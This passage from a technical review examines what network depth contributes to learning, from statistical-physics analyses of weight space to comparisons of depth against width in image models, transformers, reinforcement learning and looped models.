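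A simpler explanation for part of this is that the hidden neurons end up in a different order in each training run. Over many runs, the 15 weights leaving a given input must therefore have the same average, as must the 15 weights entering a given output. All 225 middle weights must have the same average, because they connect neurons that are interchangeable at both ends. This would be true even if every middle weight in every trained network were exactly right for that network.

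The fitted values of $h$ form about as many peaks on the input side as there are inputs, and about as many on the output side as there are outputs. In the middle they all lie near −0.0065. Zou and Huang interpret the peaks as redundant encoding and robust decoding, but pooling networks with different neuron orders would produce these peaks anyway. Pooling could also help make the whole deep network look smooth, while it can't affect the single-layer network, which has no hidden neurons to reorder.

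They did examine the effect of reordering by adding reordered copies of some networks to the collection and fitting the model again. The entropy was higher but the curve was equally smooth, so more mixing doesn't break the curve. A more informative test would be to put the neurons of all the networks in a common order before fitting, which would remove the mixing.

The best evidence for a loose middle layer comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the Ising model. Zou and Huang trained a larger network, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, on the full MNIST images. They set the weights between the hidden layers at random, froze them and trained the rest, and the network still learned the task. The frozen layer contained 10,000 of the 89,400 weights. The result shows that the outer layers can adapt to a random middle, but not that the middle weights could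 change freely once the outer layers have adapted. It also isn't clearly evidence in favour of depth, because training may add little to a layer that works equally well with random weights.

### Solid ends and a liquid centre

Zou and Huang's result agreed with an earlier theory in Yoshino's *From complex to simple* (2019), which extended Gardner's volume to deep networks with real-valued weights. This volume is hard to calculate because each output of a deep network depends on the weights of all layers. Yoshino treated the outputs of the hidden neurons as additional unknowns, so that each layer interacts only with its neighbours.

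He found that as the number of examples grows, the layers next to the input and output become constrained first, and the constrained regions then spread inwards. Their thickness grows only with the logarithm of $\alpha$, here the number of examples divided by the width, so a deep enough network keeps a liquid centre where very different weights are compatible with the same data.

Yoshino inferred that the number of random examples a network can store grows exponentially with depth, but a simple count rules this out. A network with $L$ layers of weights and $N$ neurons per layer can give at most about $(e\alpha)^{N^2L}$ different sets of answers to $\alpha N$ examples, while there are $2^{\alpha N^2}$ possible sets. So $\alpha$ can't be much larger than $L\log_2(e\alpha)$, which limits it to about 77 for ten layers of weights. Yoshino's calculation ignores loops in the interactions between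 layers, which may explain the error. The picture of a liquid centre could still be right.

Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, tested that picture on MNIST images. They simulated the weights and hidden neurons of a ten-layer network like particles at a very low temperature. The network reached about 98% test accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They then copied a partly trained network several times, let each copy continue separately, and measured how similar the copies remained. Layers near the input and output stayed similar across copies, while the central layers soon had almost nothing in common.

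The copies all start with their neurons in the same order, which avoids the main problem with pooling separate training runs. However, neurons in a liquid layer might gradually trade roles, which would make the copies look more different than they are. The main results also come from layers of only about ten neurons.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) found a different pattern in networks that learn from examples labelled by another network of the same shape. The match between each layer's weights and those of the labelling network got steadily worse from the first layer to the last. In that setting the deeper layers are the least determined, and there is no liquid centre between two solid ends. Whether the middle of a network is loose therefore seems to depend on the task and the amount of data.

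### Later tests with binary weights

The closest later test of connectedness gave roughly the opposite result to Zou and Huang's. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) trained binary networks to nearly zero training error. They then moved from one solution to another by flipping the differing weights in random order, and recorded the highest training error along the way. This method measures the network's errors directly, so it doesn't need a statistical model of the weights.

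For a binary perceptron trained on 1,503 synthetic examples, the barriers fell towards zero as the number of weights grew, and the same happened with a hidden layer of 101 neurons. For a network with two hidden layers, trained to tell odd digits from even ones, matching the order of the neurons lowered the barriers considerably, but they didn't seem to approach zero as the network widened. Large barriers also remained in a network with three hidden layers of 1,001 neurons trained on Fashion-MNIST, and in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding a bend to the path and optimising its position lowered them further but didn't remove them.

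These experiments don't isolate depth either, since the single-layer network learned synthetic data and the deep ones learned images. A barrier on a random path also doesn't prove that two solutions are disconnected, because another order of flips might avoid it. But the results show that a single-layer binary network can have well-connected solutions if it has enough weights for its data. Zou and Huang's single-layer network had far fewer than that, with 200 weights for 60,000 images.

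Other researchers have counted binary weight settings, though such counts can't show whether the settings form one region or many. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings give each number of training errors, as Pakman and colleagues later did for training and test accuracy together. On images of the digits 0 and 1, adding a hidden layer to a single-layer network preserved the general shape of the distribution. The paper left a systematic comparison of networks with more layers to future work.

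No direct replication of Zou and Huang's comparison appears to exist as of December 2026. Researchers could make a better comparison using the random walk of Baldassi and colleagues. They would train binary networks with zero, one and two hidden layers and about the same number of weights, then flip weights one at a time, rejecting any flip that lowers accuracy below a common threshold. How far each walk gets would show how well connected the solutions are, without an Ising model or averaging over neuron orders.

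## From 2020: what depth adds at a fixed number of parameters

Zou and Huang's deep network had more than three times as many weights as the single-layer network they compared it with, so it was hard to tell what the extra layers contributed. Researchers who study practical networks often avoid this problem by fixing the number of weights, which they usually call parameters, and making deeper networks narrower. When all layers have the same width, the number of parameters is proportional to the depth and to the square of the width, so a network four times as deep has to be half as wide.

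Papers on image networks mostly measure depth by counting the layers of weights between input and output. In a transformer, a "layer" is a block of two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward network with one hidden layer then processes each token separately.

### Image networks

By 2016 engineers had built residual networks with 1,001 layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made them much shorter and wider instead. These are the test errors of three networks with roughly 10 million parameters each:

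| Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 40 | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 1,001 | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |

The 1,001-layer network reached an error of 4.64% on CIFAR-10 with smaller training batches, nearly closing its gap with the 40-layer network. The shallowest network wasn't always the best, though. In another set of runs with 17 million parameters, 22 layers gave a lower error (4.38%) than 16 layers (4.56%). With about 36 million parameters, 28 layers gave a lower error (4.17%) than 40 layers (4.66%).

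Depth also makes a network slower, because a processor can do the work within a layer in parallel but has to finish one layer before it starts the next. The 40-layer network trained eight times as fast as the 1,001-layer one, so a comparison at equal training time would favour width even more. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that the strength of residual networks lies mainly in their residual blocks and that depth is supplementary. Their shallowest network still had 16 layers, so their results only show how deep networks compare with much deeper ones.

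Adding layers can raise a network's test loss even when the network fits all its training data. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept the width fixed and used networks large enough to fit all the training images. As they added layers, the test loss fell at first and then rose. The extra parameters don't explain the rise, because adding parameters through width kept lowering the test error. Since the networks also fit the training images, the rise must come from the kind of solution that very deep networks reach.

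Plain convolutional networks showed the same pattern. With enough layers, their test accuracy fell to about that of a fully connected network. Nichani and colleagues found a possible reason in linear convolutional networks of infinite width, whose predictions for a new image depend on its similarity to the training images. In the usual design, as depth grows, this similarity becomes a pixel-by-pixel comparison that does not account for how neighbouring pixels relate. They also note that the studies in which test loss kept improving with depth used networks that did not fit their training data completely. Depth may therefore do less harm when data are plentiful.

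*Non-deep Networks* (Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues, 2021) reduced the depth to 12 layers on ImageNet by running three streams of layers side by side, each at a different image resolution. The best accuracy, 80.7%, required longer training, larger images and averaging over ten crops of each test image. Without these measures, a 12-layer network needed 55 million parameters and more than three times as much computation to match a 50-layer residual network with 26 million parameters (77.7% against 77.5%). A smaller 12-layer network with 19 million parameters reached 75.2%, while a 34-layer residual network with 22 million reached 74.1%.

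The shallow networks also used different building blocks, so depth wasn't the only difference. Their speed advantage depended on hardware. The 55-million-parameter network classified 249 images per second when spread over three graphics processors, compared with 207 for the 50-layer network, but only 154 on a single processor.

### The shape of language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to about 1.5 billion parameters on web text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). At a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of depth to width had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios clearly departed from this trend.

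Lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters, because the loss in the same experiments was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. The parameter count left out the embeddings, a table that turns each of 50,257 tokens into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. This table has about 216 million entries in the 6-layer model and 80 million in the 48-layer one. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embeddings, performance seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers.

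Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argued that depth helps, but only in models that are wide enough. They trained models with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters, using a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. Among small models with the same number of parameters, the deeper ones did no better than the shallower ones and sometimes did worse, but among larger models the deeper ones did better.

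Levine and colleagues explain this by how many relations between tokens a network can express. An attention layer combines three copies of its input, so $L$ layers can combine up to about $3^L$. The number of relations therefore grows extremely fast with depth, until the width limits it. They proved this for a simplified transformer without normalisation or the usual nonlinear functions. Up to a depth of about $\log_3$ of the width, a shallower network must be enormously wider to express as many relations. Beyond that depth, widening helps about as much as deepening.

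In the trained models, the width at which extra layers began to pay was about $154\times1.057^L$. This gives a best size for each depth:

| Layers | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 13 million |
| 24 | 590 | 99 million |
| 48 | 2,200 | 2.8 billion |
| 96 | 32,000 | 1.2 trillion |

The width should therefore double about every 12 layers. The simplified theory, taken literally, predicts that it triples with every layer, so the experiments support the exponential form of the prediction but not its rate. By this fit, the language model GPT-3, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, was too deep, and 80 layers would have been best. The fit also implies that its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, were too shallow. However, GPT-3 is almost 300 times as large as any model in the experiments, so the estimate of its best depth extrapolates far beyond the data.

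Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, traded width for depth by narrowing only the feed-forward networks as they added layers, keeping the embeddings and the size of each attention layer fixed. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

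| Parameters | Best number of layers | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Most of the gain came from the first few layers. Going from one layer to two improved performance dramatically, while going from two to four helped much less. Performance got worse once the feed-forward networks became narrower than the rest of the model. Because each layer has its own attention, the deeper models also used more of their parameters for attention, so the result mixes the benefit of depth with the benefit of more attention.

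Petty and colleagues then tested compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence has to interpret it as an object. Deeper models did better, but on three of the four tasks the gain stopped after two to six layers. Up to six layers, deeper models still generalised better when compared at points in training where their perplexity was equal, so the gain did not come only from being better language models. On sentences with unfamiliar structures, such as more deeply nested clauses, models of every depth failed. This is evidence against the idea that added layers automatically learn the hierarchy of language.

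Training time grew almost linearly with depth at a fixed number of parameters. Petty and colleagues therefore recommend shallower models than usual, which could also process more text in the same time.

### Layers that trained models hardly use

Several groups examined what the later layers of trained language models do, instead of training models of different depths. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) cut layers out of models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, then briefly trained the remaining layers to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, kept most of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions until they had removed nearly half its layers, after which its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% of layers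 for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models.

By contrast, removing any layers hurt performance on mathematical word problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers store and retrieve knowledge while the later ones matter for reasoning. Removing layers also removes parameters, and the remaining layers were trained as part of a deeper network, so the experiment doesn't show that a 40-layer model trained from scratch would do as well.

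Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked directly for deeper computation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' additions to the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs, became much smaller relative to that total about halfway through the network. When a layer in the second half was skipped, the later layers' outputs and the predictions for tokens further along in the text changed little. But the prediction for the current token depended on these layers as much as on the earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction.

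They also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. On both mathematics problems and questions that require several steps of reasoning, the later layers were no more important for the harder examples. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

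Architecture alone doesn't seem to cause this, and training on general text might be partly responsible. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, especially in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer. Their main tests used few examples, often ten or twenty, so they could have missed a weak effect.

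Later results are mixed. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters under-used their depth regardless of size, training method or task. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on a relational reasoning task, found some evidence that larger models need fewer layers for easier questions. The evidence was strongest in models with less constrained training.

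### The curse of depth

In 2025 Wenfang Sun and colleagues named this under-use the "curse of depth" and traced it to the way transformers normalise their signals. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction. After $L$ layers the residual stream has a length of about $\sqrt L$. After 64 layers its length is therefore about 8, and the vector added by the next layer is only about an eighth as long. Late layers could compensate with larger outputs, but weight decay discourages the large weights they would need.

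Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. *IMU-1* (2026) adopts this method and describes it as giving deeper layers a proportional impact. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method did not improve the use of depth and that computation was concentrated in earlier layers.

A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the 64th layer adds a vector of length 1/8 to a stream of length about 2.2, or 6% of the stream's length, compared with 13% without the scaling. The scaling limits the stream's growth but reduces the late layers' share of it, at least before training adjusts the weights. In the same study, models that gained layers gradually during training did use their depth more, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

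*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of depth by training models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. Layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant, and the last ones passed their input on almost unchanged. The gradients remained stable, so exploding or vanishing gradients don't explain this.

Models that under-use their depth can still improve steadily as layers are added. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to most layers being similar. Similar layers can act like estimators whose errors average out, and averaging $n$ independent estimates divides their mean squared error by $n$. This kind of improvement doesn't require layers to build on each other, so parallel computation could in principle provide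 it too. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that shape would matter little if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones.

The depth at which extra layers stop helping also depends on the network's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs with up to 512 layers, choosing the best learning rate for each. The standard design improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. The DeepNet design kept improving at every depth, and the LayerRoPE design, which widens the residual stream, had the lowest loss throughout. These comparisons are between designs of the same depth, so they don't show whether the parameters in the extra layers would have helped more if they had been used to widen the network.

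### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The strongest case for depth comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers, but Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The robots had to reach a given goal and were scored by how many of 1,000 time steps they spent close to it. The networks used residual connections and normalisation, and learned partly by predicting which states lie on the way to which goals.

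Deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high as 4-layer networks on tasks with robot arms, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on some tasks with humanoid robots. These ratios are so large partly because the shallow networks did so badly. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer network struggled and fell, while a 256-layer network learned to vault the wall. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for one maze and 64 for another.

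Extra width helped much less than extra depth. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared the two, a network with eight layers of width 256 beat every wider network with four layers, including one of width 2,048. That four-layer network had about 35 million parameters, whereas even a network with 32 layers of width 256 has only about 2 million, so the number of parameters can't explain the advantage of depth. The advantage was largest for the humanoid, which has 268 input numbers, and smallest for a robot arm with 17, although three environments are too few to establish a trend.

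These results don't contradict the language model studies. Eight layers is shallow for a language model, and Petty and colleagues also found their largest gains in the first few layers. The jumps at 64 layers and beyond are harder to reconcile with rapidly diminishing returns. One difference is that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. A slightly better network reaches new situations and learns from them, which can turn a small advantage into a new ability. The experiments don't separate this effect from a gain in what the network can represent. Larger batches also helped the deeper networks but hardly helped the 4-layer ones, so the best training settings changed with depth.

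### Repeating the same layers

Another way to separate depth from the number of parameters is to apply the same block of layers several times, as looped transformers do. This adds sequential steps without adding parameters. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the looped language models in the Ouro family match the performance of ordinary models two to three times as large.

However, each repeat takes as much computation as a new layer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared language models that performed the same number of layer computations per token but repeated a block 1 to 8 times. Models with more repeats had a shorter block, so they had fewer parameters at the same depth. The results fitted a rule that a block repeated $r$ times is worth $r^{0.46}$ times its own parameters. The exponent would be 0 if repeats added nothing and 1 if they were as good as new blocks.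 By this rule, a block repeated eight times is worth about 2.6 different blocks.

This is fairly direct evidence that extra steps are useful in themselves, since the repeats add no parameters. It also suggests that much of the gain from depth comes from having different weights in each layer. The balance may depend on the task. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) notes that earlier work found looping especially helpful for reasoning. In November 2026, *Loo-P beyond Language* presented a better way to scale up looped models, but they still performed worse than models with independent layers at the same amount of computation.
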